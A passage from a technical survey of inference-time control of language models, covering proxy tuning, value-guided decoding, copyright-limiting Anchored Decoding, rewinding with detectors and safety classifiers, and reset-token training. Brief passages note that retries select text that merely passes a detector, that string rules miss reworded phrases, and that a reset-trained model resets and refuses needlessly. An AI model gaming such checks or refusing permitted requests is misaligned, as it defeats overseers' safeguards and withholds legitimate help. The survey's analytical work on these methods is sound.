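The method multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small untuned model's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In an invented example, a user asks about a popular myth. Tuning has raised the small model's probability of opening with "There", as in "There is no evidence", from 0.05 to 0.50, and lowered "Yes" from 0.40 to 0.10. The ratio is 10 for "There" and 0.25 for "Yes", so the odds of "There" against "Yes" rise 40-fold in the large model. If "Yes" was ten times as likely as "There" in the large model before the adjustment, "There" is now four times as likely as "Yes".

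*Between Language and Models* (Liu, 2026) reports experiments in which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and its untuned version steered larger untuned models from the same 2023 family. Averaged over five measures, this steering closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and chat models at 13 billion parameters, and 88% at 70 billion.

Results varied widely between tasks. On open-ended instructions, the steered 70-billion-parameter model almost matched the chat version, with a win rate of 88.0% against 90.4%. On arithmetic word problems, steering raised its score from 9.6% to 32.0%, closing about half the gap to the chat version's 51.8%. The small chat model alone scored 23.0%. Liu's analysis of individual tokens suggests that steering mostly changes style and the way a model sets up its reasoning. On a test of common misconceptions, the tokens whose probability rose most occur in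 phrases such as "is a common myth".

Sometimes it is better to use the small tuned model alone than to steer a larger model with it. Liu steered two large models with a 7-billion-parameter code model and tested them on two Python programming benchmarks. In three of the four comparisons, the code model did better alone, and it also takes much less compute to run.

Liu also varied $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0. Answers became steadily more truthful as $\alpha$ increased, but were most informative at 0.4. Above that, the model increasingly declined to answer.

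All three models have to run at every step. When run one after another, they took about 2.4 times as long as a directly tuned model at 13 billion parameters and 1.5 times as long at 70 billion. In a pilot test, running them in parallel on three GPUs nearly eliminated the delay but still required hardware for all three models.

The subtraction also requires all three models to use the same vocabulary, since token 500 may be a different word in another vocabulary. Hayase and colleagues avoid this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. In their test, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination beat both Llama alone and the small tuned model.

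### Value-guided decoding

The two small models act as an indirect measure of what the developer wants. If a reward model, a network that scores replies, can measure it directly, the controller can use those scores instead. Suppose $V(v)$ estimates how good the reply will be if token $v$ comes next. Always taking the token with the highest value would soon produce strange text, because the estimate is imperfect and takes no account of fluency. The usual remedy is to choose new probabilities $p^*$ that maximise expected value minus a penalty for departing from the model's own probabilities $p$:

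$$\sum_v p^*(v)\,V(v) \;-\; \beta \sum_v p^*(v) \log\frac{p^*(v)}{p(v)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence. To find the maximum, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $p^*(v)$ to zero:

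$$V(v) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p^*(v)}{p(v)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $p^*(v)$ gives $p(v)\,e^{V(v)/\beta}$ times a constant that is the same for every token. Rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$p^*(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{V(v)/\beta}}{\sum_w p(w)\,e^{V(w)/\beta}}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The formula adds a bias of $V(v)/\beta$ to the logits, and the controller recalculates this bias at every step.

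The earlier numbers show why this is a good compromise. Let "no" have probability 0.20 and value 1, let every other token have value 0, and set $\beta$ to 0.5. The bias is then 2, which raises the probability of "no" to 0.65. The objective is 0.41, compared with 0.20 if the controller changes nothing and 0.195 if it always picks "no".

$V$ can measure anything that depends on the finished reply. *Length Value Model* (2026) applies the same formula to the predicted length of the reply, with the sign reversed to favor shorter replies.

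### When the formula is exact

For a single step, the formula is exact for any $V$. Whether it also produces the best distribution over whole replies depends on what $V$ measures. *EXACT* (2026) derives the solution for whole replies, which has the same shape, with the probability of each reply $y$ proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward for the finished text. Adding this up over all the replies that share an opening gives the rule for each token, and it matches the formula above only if

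$$V(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over the ways the base model might finish the reply. A format rule is a special case. If the reward is 0 for valid text and minus infinity for invalid text, $e^{V/\beta}$ equals $c$, the probability of a valid ending that an exact grammar method needs.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) use the plain average reward instead in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, an early account of value guidance. They prove that this solves a token-by-token objective that values each token as if the base model would write everything after it without help. But the controller will also steer those later tokens, which the plain average doesn't account for. *Q♯* (2025) argues that such guidance can lead to both lower reward and a large divergence from the base model.

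Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while token B leads to 1 half the time and to 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal, so Mudgal and colleagues' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. With strong steering ($\beta = 0.1$), the exact rule multiplies the odds of B against A by 74, because after B the controller can still steer toward the ending with reward 1. With weaker steering ($\beta = 1$), it multiplies them by only 1.13. The average reward is therefore a good approximation only when steering is weak.

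At the other extreme, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the exact values approach those of the best achievable outcome as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains its reward model for that case, to score an unfinished text by its best possible completion.

### Guides that can't judge an unfinished reply

All of this assumes that $V$ can be estimated from an unfinished reply, but most reward models learn only from finished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model may give unfinished text any score. For example, it could score every unfinished text 0 and give the correct reward only when the last token arrives. This model would rank finished replies perfectly but have no effect on generation until the last token.

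ARGS uses a reward model in this way, and Dong, Teleki and Caverlee (2024) list it beside Mudgal and colleagues' method in *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement*. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ARGS on Qwen3-1.7B in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. On 100 general instructions, it lowered the average score that a separate reward model gave the replies from 1.81 to −9.57. On 100 harmful requests, it raised the average from −6.47 to −3.51, so a test on safety alone would have suggested that it worked.

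As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues cut the preferred and rejected replies in the training data to the same length and train the reward model on these openings as well as on the whole replies. Its scores then reflect how likely an opening is to lead to the preferred reply. The result still doesn't match any single model trained on whole replies, because each length of opening implies a slightly different target.

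Hu and colleagues instead train a value model whose values, averaged over all positions in a reply, must equal the reward for the finished text. This raised the two scores to 5.53 and 16.25. The model that graded the replies came from the same series as the one that supervised the training, so some of the gain may reflect shared preferences.

Value guidance can also be slow. A value model that reads one text at a time needs a separate forward pass for each candidate token, so controllers usually score only the most likely candidates. Mudgal and colleagues use less computation by generating several continuations of a few tokens each and keeping the one with the highest value. This method reached the same reward as generating whole replies and keeping the best, with up to ten times fewer samples.

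### Steering only where the model is uncertain

A controller can also save computation by steering only some tokens. Hu and colleagues compared ways of deciding when to intervene, including at random, only near the start, and when the model's entropy is high, meaning it spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. Entropy was the most reliable signal, and steering 20% to 80% of tokens gave the best balance between reward and computation. Qwen3 base models with as few as 20% of tokens steered could match or surpass the fully instruction-trained versions.

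A small chat model can serve as the guide at these uncertain points. In Nudging, a 2025 method, it chooses the next token whenever the large base model's top token falls below a probability threshold. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested this on nine models and six benchmarks. Some combinations improved a great deal, while others did worse than the base model alone. Pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do badly. According to Gan and colleagues, a guide often struggles at the same points as the base model, and a bad token from the guide makes the next step uncertain too.

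The first suspected cause was mismatched vocabularies, but the results had no significant relation to how often the guide's token was among the base model's 50 most likely. Limiting the guide to 15% of tokens didn't help either, and lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 54% to 46% for a Qwen guide and a Gemma base model. A high rate of intervention is therefore better treated as a warning, which a developer can check for on a small sample before a full test.

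Their own method, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities instead of letting the guide decide:

$$P = \alpha P_{\text{guide}} + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{base}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{g}{g + b} + 0.1\,P_{\text{base}}(t)$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the highest probabilities that the guide and the base model assign to any token, $t$ is the guide's most probable token, and $\alpha$ can't exceed 1. If $g$ is 0.60 and $b$ is 0.30, the guide gets about two-thirds of the weight.

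The evidence for this formula is weak. Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% over Nudging, but that figure comes from a 100-question sample on which the score rose from 0.10 to 0.15. On the full test sets, BlendIn gained 0 to 2 points, all within the margin of error. The samples also look unreliable. With a Qwen guide and a Llama base model, Nudging scored 0.03 on the sample from one safety test and 0.52 on the full set, a difference too large to be chance. The finding about high intervention rates is more useful than the blending method.

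### Limiting copied text

The methods so far pull a model toward a guide. Anchored Decoding limits how far a model may move away from one. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use it to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted passages that it memorized in training. They run a powerful "risky" model next to a small "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the controller looks for the distribution closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's stays within a budget. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

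$$p^*(v) \propto p_{\text{safe}}(v)^{w}\; p_{\text{risky}}(v)^{1-w}$$

The controller sets the weight $w$ to 0 if the risky model is already within budget, and otherwise raises it just far enough.

A geometric mean suits this purpose better than BlendIn's ordinary average. Suppose the next word of a memorized passage has probability 0.9 under the risky model and 0.001 under the safe one. With equal weights, an ordinary average gives it 0.45. The geometric mean gives it 0.03 before rescaling, so it ranks below a word that has probability 0.05 under both models.

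The user sets an allowance $k$ per token for departing from the safe model, and the controller carries over whatever it doesn't use. At most steps the two models give similar probabilities, so little is used and more is left for the steps where the risky model has something useful to add. If the risky model assigns a few of the prompt's tokens a much higher probability than the safe model does, it has probably memorized the source, so the controller starts with a negative balance. The first part of the reply then relies on the safe model, which makes sense because copying in He and colleagues' tests mostly began near the start.

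The test used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a 1.8-billion-parameter model as the safe one. The table compares settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that a search supported. A language model graded fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
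|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| Blocking word sequences found in a source text | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| Taking common words from the safe model | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

The risky model ran only about 1.1 times slower, because the safe model is much smaller. For pairs of models with different vocabularies, He and colleagues use a byte-level version built on earlier work by Hayase and colleagues. It gave similar results on five other pairs. All the large models in these tests were base models.

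He and colleagues prove that the total divergence over a reply never exceeds the budget, but the model can still copy a passage. Reproducing a passage with certainty uses an amount of the budget equal to the negative logarithm of the passage's probability under the safe model. If the safe model gives each token a probability of 5%, copying 50 tokens uses about 150 units. With $k = 1$ and a limit of 200 tokens, the total budget is 200, so the rule would allow the copy once enough unused budget had accumulated. The bound also applies only to the average over possible replies. A stricter version that limits the worst case had a better trade-off on fluency but a worse one on factuality. Neither version prevents the copying of text that the safe model itself has memorized.

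### Choosing a method and its strength

| Method | Extra work per token | Strength setting | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | Almost none | $b$ | No second model |
| SWAI | Looking up scores in a table | Size of the bias | A new table for each tokenizer |
| Proxy tuning | Two small models | $\alpha$ | Shared, or converted to bytes |
| Value guidance | A value for each candidate | $\beta$ | Depends on the value model |
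| BlendIn | A guide model at uncertain positions | Threshold and $\alpha$ | Blends only shared tokens |
| Anchored Decoding | One small model | Budget $k$ | Shared, or converted to bytes |

All except the first two need a second model's output during generation, which makes them hard to use outside an engine that the developer controls. Liu still applied proxy tuning to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, which returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Five tokens were enough for answering multiple-choice questions about recent news, where proxy tuning raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, but not for writing a reply.

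A plain instruction to a chat model is a sensible baseline that takes almost no effort, though several of these experiments left it out. If that falls short, the developer can start with a weak setting and increase it gradually, measuring the wanted quality and the general usefulness of the replies separately. A combined score can hide the point at which one starts to fall, as informativeness did in Liu's test while truthfulness was still rising. Recording the KL divergence at each decoding step can help the developer decide where to check the text for errors, since a sudden jump shows that the controller is moving probability away from tokens the model rated as highly likely.

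## After each token: checking the text and going back

A mask can rule out a token before the engine draws it, but some faults exist only once the text is written, such as a wrong sum, a cliché made of five ordinary words, or a column name that isn't in the database. A controller at hook 3 can check what the model has written, delete the faulty part and have the model rewrite it.

### The procedure

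```
failed = empty           # rejected tokens, stored under the text before them
tries  = 0
repeat:
    save logits, grammar state and sampler counts for this position
    token = sample(logits, lowered for the tokens in failed[text so far])
    append token
    if the detector finds a fault:
        tries = tries + 1
        if tries > limit: stop and report the fault
        k = position of the first token to delete
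        add the token at k to failed[text before k]
        cut the text and the KV cache so that they end before k
        restore the logits, grammar state and sampler counts saved at k
until token is the end marker
```

Saving the logits avoids a forward pass after each rewind. But the logits for a window of 100 tokens can take 20 megabytes per request, so some controllers save only those of the most likely tokens.

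The controller should index each rejected token by the text before it, not by its position number. Suppose it rejects "no" at position 40, then goes back to position 25 and generates different text. "No" may now be correct at position 40, but a ban tied to the position number would still block it.

After going back, the controller has to change something before the next attempt, because greedy decoding would otherwise produce the same text, and under sampling a likely fault remains likely. *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a token's probability by $(1-\gamma)^n$, where $n$ is the number of times the controller has gone back over that token. It sets $\gamma$ to 0.7 for database queries, so a token keeps 30% of its probability after one rewind and 9% after two. Other controllers ban the token, change the model's activations, or add a sentence after the rewind.

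*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the unwanted word's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list of unwanted words, but the user has asked for an essay about tapestries. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, the 0.99 falls to 0.0099, still about 20 times the probability of "Mural". A filter then removes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which leaves only "Tapestry". The controller accepts the word and ignores the violation at that position, so it doesn't loop.

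The limit on retries should count only failures. In IterGen's published example for database queries, the counter goes up with every column or table name the model writes, valid or not, and the loop ends at 20, so a long, correct query could be cut short.

### Models with recurrent layers

Cutting the KV cache is enough only if all the model's layers use attention. Many current models, including Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, also have recurrent layers, which combine all the earlier text into one state of fixed size. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, give a common form of the update:

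$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here $S$ is a matrix, $v_t$ and $k_t$ are vectors computed from the newest token, and $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older information fade. Each new token changes the whole matrix, so no part of it belongs to the latest tokens alone. Reversing the update would require all the old vectors and a division by $\alpha_t$ at every step. If $\alpha_t$ were 0.9 throughout, going back 50 tokens would multiply any rounding error by nearly 200.

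The engine therefore has to save copies of the state, called checkpoints. *Tandem* (2026) describes how the open-source engine llama.cpp restores the newest checkpoint at or before the chosen point and reprocesses the tokens in between. In the model tested there, each checkpoint takes about 50 megabytes. The standard server saves them where user messages begin or end and near the end of a prompt, which suits a chat but not a controller that goes back within a reply. If the nearest checkpoint is at the start of a 1,000-token reply, deleting the last ten tokens means reprocessing the other 990. Saving a checkpoint every 50 tokens would reduce that to 49 at most, but would take about a gigabyte for a reply of that length.

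ReplaySSM saves a checkpoint and the inputs from up to 16 tokens after it. It can drop any of those tokens by moving a pointer, but it can't undo tokens once it has merged them into the checkpoint. This suits speculative decoding, which discards a few tokens at a time. A controller that deletes whole sentences still needs older checkpoints.

When a controller goes back, it has to return all the stored state to the same token. *HybridSpec* (2026) lists three parts of this state for one family of models: the attention cache, the recurrent states and a separate cache for convolutions, which are layers that combine a few neighboring tokens. If the controller rolls back only the attention cache, the deleted text still influences the reply through the recurrent layers.

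### Choosing a detector

| Detector | What it examines | When it can judge | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rule | The text | When the pattern is complete | Misses a reworded version |
| Grammar or program check | The parsed text | When a name or statement is complete | Rejects text that later words would make valid |
| Token probability or entropy | The logits | At every token | Confuses uncertainty with error |
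| Safety classifier | The text, using another model | At every token, sentence or claim | Reacts to keywords |
| Activation probe | The model's own activations | At every token | Stops working when the model changes |

Rewinding makes sense only for an error that later text can't repair. Melcer and colleagues built a checker that finds undefined names in unfinished Python programs. It has to accept `example(foo.bar` even if `foo` is not yet defined, because the rest of the line could still define it. They designed the checker to miss some errors rather than reject valid code. Word filters have a similar problem when a harmless word starts with, or contains, an offensive one.

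High entropy is weak evidence of a mistake, since a model may be choosing between several good synonyms. A model can also be confidently wrong. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026), a study of code generation, syntax checks and test runs determine whether the program has a fault. The controller first goes back to the line named in the error message. It uses entropy and similar signals only after two failures there, to find a different place to restart.

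Developers who use safety classifiers must also choose how often to check the text. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as it arrives. *SentGuard* (2026) checks after each sentence, on the grounds that checking every token often means judging incomplete thoughts, while checking only the whole reply is too late to intervene. *C-SafeGen* (2026) splits the output into claims and goes back when a claim's safety scores are too close to the unsafe categories.

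Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. If a classifier checks after every token and wrongly flags harmless text once in 1,000 checks, and the errors are independent, it will flag 39% of harmless 500-token replies at least once. If it checks only after each sentence, with 25 sentences per reply and the same error rate per check, it will flag 2.5% of them.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) compares when classifiers raise an alarm with where human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Two classifiers trained on token labels, including Qwen3Guard's, tended to react well before that token. NExT-Guard's developers, who offer a competing tool, attribute this to keywords. But an early alarm can also be a correct forecast. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested a probe that reads a safety score from activations the model already computes. The researchers generated eight continuations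 for each of 500 unfinished replies. Continuations were unsafe more often when the unfinished text had a higher score, even if that text was safe so far. An early alarm does more harm in a system that ends the reply than in one that deletes a sentence and tries again.

A probe takes little enough compute to run on everything, and a slower model can then check what it flags. *PGuard* (2026) supports this arrangement and can save more time by scoring only some of the tokens.

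### Using the model as its own judge

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, introduced an early rewinding method that needs no separate detector. The controller has the model write a few tokens ahead, then asks the same model whether the reply is harmful. It asks twice with the answer options swapped, to cancel any preference for "A" or "B", and averages the results into a score between −1 and 1. It then returns to the start of the passage and explores again, choosing the branch with the highest value of

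$$v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $v$ is the branch's average score, $p$ is its probability under the model, $n$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the number of visits to all the branches at that point, and $c$ sets how much to favor branches with few visits. When the search ends, the controller keeps the most-visited branch and moves on to the next passage. RAIN therefore rewinds as a routine part of a search, even when it has found no fault.

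On a set of sensitive questions, RAIN raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless replies, as judged by GPT-4, from 82% to 97%, but took about four times as long as ordinary generation. Picking the best of 500 complete replies from the same model gave 88%, so searching partway through the reply made a large difference. The gain depended on how accurately the model recognized harmful replies. LLaMA 30B was 81% accurate, while the 7-billion-parameter version was 52% accurate, barely better than chance, and its share of harmless replies rose by only five points. These LLaMA models had no safety training, so the figures are a poor guide to the gain on a current chat model.

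Gupta and Kumar, in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026, listed at ICML), look for reasoning errors in the model's activations. At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, their controller compares the activation vector for the current step with the one before. It raises an alarm only if the vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.6, and a prediction computed from that layer has high entropy. The controller then discards the step, adds a small correction to the layer's output and runs the step again. It chooses the correction from 142 vectors that Gupta and Kumar derived from the differences between wrong and correct solutions.

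The table gives the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, greedy decoding | 28.8% |
| Asking the model to check each step | 19.8% |
| A fixed steering vector, with no detector or rewind | 29.0% |
| Majority vote over 16 replies | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, greedy decoding | 35.2% |
| Latent Phase-Shift Rollback | 44.0% |

The method solved 80 problems that greedy decoding missed and lost only 4, so chance can't explain the gain. But the experiments don't show that going back caused it. None of them tests rewinding without steering, steering at the alarm without rewinding, or intervening at random moments. On 100 validation problems, the method scored 44.3% when it rewound one token, 41.8% with two and 39.1% with three. The 28.8% reported for no rewind matches the greedy score on the full test, so it is probably that baseline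 and not a result for steering without rewinding.

The detector is also weaker than its reported precision of 78% suggests. In a sample of 200 problems, the model got 150 wrong. The detector flagged 40 of those and 11 of the 50 that the model got right. Flagging problems at random would have given a precision of 75%.

The method also used 752 tokens per problem, about three times as many as greedy decoding. Rewinding should account for fewer than two of these tokens, since the controller went back one token at a time, an average of 1.61 times per problem. If the steered model wrote longer solutions, the extra reasoning could account for part of the gain. On GSM8K, whose problems are easier, the method scored 81.6%, against 79.8% for greedy decoding and 88.1% for voting. On 60 harder problems from the AIME competition, it made no difference. The missing controls would take little compute,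 and until someone runs them, the 44% is evidence only for steering and rewinding combined.

### How far to go back

The natural place to restart is the beginning of the faulty unit. IterGen's parser records where each name, expression and statement starts, so a program can delete the last column name without counting tokens. In a test on 1,034 database questions, the controller rejected any table or column name that wasn't in the database. Averaged over nine small models, accuracy was 29% without constraints, 35% with a grammar mask and 42% with IterGen. IterGen's gain over the mask was 17 points for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that often got names wrong, but about 1 point for Llama 3 8B.

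Antislop lets an unwanted phrase appear in full, then goes back to its first token. A simple token ban has to block that first token, which may also begin harmless words, so it harms the writing more. With 8,000 banned patterns, token bans lowered Gemma 3 12B's writing quality score, graded by GPT-5, from 68 to 28 out of 100. Antislop removed all the patterns, and the model scored slightly above its original 68.

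Retrying only the faulty token can still distort the output. In the earlier A and B example, where only 1% of the endings after A are valid, retrying just the second token leaves A at the start of 90% of replies, the same share as with a mask. Restarting from the beginning reduces that share to the correct 9.1%, but takes about ten tries.

Melcer and colleagues treat these as two settings of one algorithm that differ only in how far they go back. Their method goes back to a randomly chosen point between the two. After a fault, it removes the probability of the rejected text and recalculates the probability of each earlier token. It then applies the acceptance test of speculative decoding from the start of the text, using the old text as the draft and the new probabilities in place of the large model's. At the first token that fails, it draws a replacement and continues generating.

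Suppose the invalid ending after A in the example is always the same token. The rejected reply had probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and excluding it lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.009/0.109, or about 0.083. The controller therefore keeps A only 9% of the time and otherwise switches to B. About 9% of the finished replies start with A, which is close to the exact answer, and most need just one rewind. The method does much worse if the invalid endings are 99 different tokens, each with probability 0.01. Excluding one of them then lowers the probability of A so little that the controller keeps A 99.9% of the time, and about three-quarters of the finished replies still start with A.

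Melcer and colleagues tested this on writing tasks in which Mistral 7B had to avoid a particular vowel. With a mask, the model satisfied the rule by misspelling words. Its instructions for tying a tie without the letter "i" included "necktube" and "unches". Human raters gave the masked texts an average of 3.56 out of 5, against 4.52 for the new method and 4.68 for text with no restriction. The new method needed 4.2 model calls per finished token. ASAp, which restarts from the beginning, needed 321 and often produced only a few words before it reached its limit of 2,000 calls.

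In a programming test, the checker for undefined names rarely found anything, so the choice of method mattered less. Across the benchmark, a 15-billion-parameter model solved 30.6% of tasks on the first attempt without a checker, 30.8% with a mask, and 31.6% with either ASAp or the new method. *AdapTrack* (2025) also addresses the distortion in code generation, by going back in proportion to the probability the constraint has ruled out.

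### When the detector gives a score

Some detectors estimate how promising an unfinished text is, and a small bias in these estimates can add up over many tokens. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with random strings of "a", "b" and "c" in which "c" is forbidden. A correct sampler would choose "a" half the time. If the detector overrates every text that ends in "a" by 10%, a sampler that follows its scores chooses "a" 52.4% of the time. Over 1,600 letters, this raises the expected number of "a"s from 800 to 838, nearly two standard deviations above the correct average.

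Their remedy, called VGB, makes going back a matter of probability. At each step, the controller either removes the last token or adds a new one, with odds of

$$V(\text{text now}) : \sum_v p(v)\,V(\text{text now} + v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $V$ is the detector's score. If a text looked good but its likely continuations score badly, the left side is larger and the controller tends to retreat. Information from later tokens can thus correct an earlier estimate. Finished texts come up in the right proportions even if the scores for unfinished ones are wrong, provided that the walk runs long enough and the final scores are correct.

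This method is slow. With a perfect detector, the controller goes back as often as it goes forward, so it needs on the order of $H^2$ steps to cover $H$ positions, or about 250,000 for a 500-token reply. Working in blocks of 50 tokens reduces this to around 100 steps, each of which generates or deletes a block.

### What retries cost

Suppose a controller checks a reply one segment at a time, and each segment fails independently with probability $q$. The expected number of attempts per segment is

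$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

If each segment has a 20% chance of failing and the controller regenerates only the failed segment, a reply of ten segments takes 12.5 segments of generation on average. Restarting the whole reply at the first fault raises the average to about 42 segments. Checking only the finished reply raises it to about 93, because only one reply in 9.3 has no fault.

Real failures aren't independent, since some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose 95% of prompts have a failure rate of 5%, and the other 5% have a failure rate of 95%. The average failure rate is 9.5%, which would mean about 1.1 attempts per segment if failures were independent. The actual average is 2.0, because each segment on a hard prompt takes 20 attempts on average. Limiting the number of attempts avoids most of those retries and affects few of the easy prompts.

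The small overhead of each rewind also adds up when rewinds are frequent. Antislop reduced throughput by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, partly because that version generates text in chunks through an ordinary completion interface and checks each chunk only after finishing it. A controller inside the engine could stop at the token that completes a banned pattern. IterGen took longer than a grammar mask on most models, but less than twice as long, and it handles only one reply at a time. Its developers note that rewinding one reply in a batch requires careful coordination with the others.

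### Text that is already on the screen

Most chat services display words as the model writes them. If the controller then deletes a sentence, the reader may already have read, copied or acted on it. The usual solution is to hold back as many tokens as the controller might delete. At 50 tokens a second, allowing a 100-token rewind means a delay of

$$\frac{100}{50} = 2 \text{ seconds}$$

before the first word appears. After that, the text arrives at normal speed until a rewind occurs. Deleting 100 tokens then causes a pause of about two seconds while the model writes replacements, plus any time the detector needs.

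*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses a small buffer of this kind with a model trained to issue its own deletion command. A controller that checks whole sentences can display each one as soon as it passes, which shortens the wait after a short sentence. However, it can't then retract a displayed sentence, even if a later check finds that the fault began there.

Actions need a stricter rule than text. If the deleted passage contained a tool call that sent an email, cutting the KV cache removes the call from the model's context but doesn't unsend the email. The controller should wait to run each tool call until every check that could delete it has finished.

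### How rewinding fails

A controller can loop even with a limit on retries at each position. It may reject a phrase at position 60, go back to position 40, reject something there, and reach position 60 again with different text before it, so the retry count for that position starts over. A limit on the total number of deleted tokens prevents this.

A fault may also have started before the restart point. If the model used the wrong formula three sentences earlier, rewriting the final sum can only produce another wrong answer, or a right one that doesn't follow from the working. Repeated failures at the same place are a sign of an earlier fault, and the controller can go back further after each one, first to the start of the phrase, then the sentence, then the paragraph.

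The hardest problem is that retries select text that passes the detector, which is not the same as good text. Suppose 20% of segments are bad, and the detector catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Among the segments that pass, the bad share is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 2.6\%$$

This is a large improvement. But on a hard prompt for which 90% of segments are bad, the same calculation gives 49% bad segments among those that pass the check. Because the controller retries until a segment passes, many rewinds are a reason to distrust the final text, even though it passed every check.

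The detector can't measure this problem, since all the remaining text has already passed its check. In one of IterGen's tests, the controller checked for private email addresses from a known collection, and the leak rate fell from 51.4% to zero. That drop is expected because the controller removes what the test counts, and it doesn't show whether other private information got through. Similarly, a string rule that rejects "voice barely above a whisper" will accept "tone barely above a whisper". *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* avoids this circularity by giving the controller only the public tests for each programming task and keeping a hidden set for the final score.

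## Training models to go back on their own

A controller that checks text after each token needs a detector, which someone has to build and run. Developers can instead train the model to do the detecting itself, by writing a special token when its text has gone wrong. The engine treats that token as a command to delete or hide the faulty text.

In the first version, *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave Llama 2 7B a backspace token that deletes the previous token and rolls back the KV cache to match. To show the model how to use it, they inserted random tokens into ordinary text, each followed by a backspace. On web text, a score for similarity to human writing was 0.85 after ordinary training and 0.84 with the backspace added. The score reached 0.91 only when they also changed the training objective to compare the model's own text with real text.

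### Discarding the whole draft

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a reset token after an unsafe opening and then start the reply again. The engine shows the user only what follows the token. The researchers designed the method for at most one reset per reply, which let them use standard training methods.

Their safety data came from a public set of prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used a safety classifier to keep only the pairs in which the better reply was safe and the worse one unsafe, about a tenth of the total. That left 1,367 pairs, and they added 12,260 pairs of ordinary chat. In early tests, an even mix of safety and chat data had made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

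Training had two stages. For the first, Zhang and colleagues cut each unsafe reply $y^-$ at random points until the classifier flagged the opening as unsafe. The model then learned to continue that opening with a reset and the safe reply $y^+$, by minimizing

$$-\log p(\text{reset} + y^+ \mid x + \text{opening of } y^-) \;-\; \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

The unsafe opening appears only as a condition, so this loss doesn't train the model to write it.

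The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. In some pairs, the preferred reply had an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply, and the rejected one was the complete unsafe reply. In others, the preferred reply was safe, and the rejected one reset partway through and then turned unsafe. Both replies in a pair share an opening, whose probability cancels out of the DPO loss, so the loss depends only on the text after it.

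Llama 3 8B learned to reset mostly in this stage. It reset on 0.2% of the safety prompts after the first stage and on 49.9% after the second. On 1,033 such prompts, 1.5% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same two stages without a reset token. For Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 6.1% with the token and 10.8% without it. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, reset training raised Llama's score from 6.68 to 7.12 and lowered Gemma's from 5.20 to 4.96.

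Many of the resets were probably unnecessary, since Llama reset on half the prompts while the comparison model answered only one in twenty unsafely. In one published example, the model refuses a request, resets, and refuses again. This may happen because no training pair penalized a needless reset alone, since the rejected reply that contained one also ended unsafely. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

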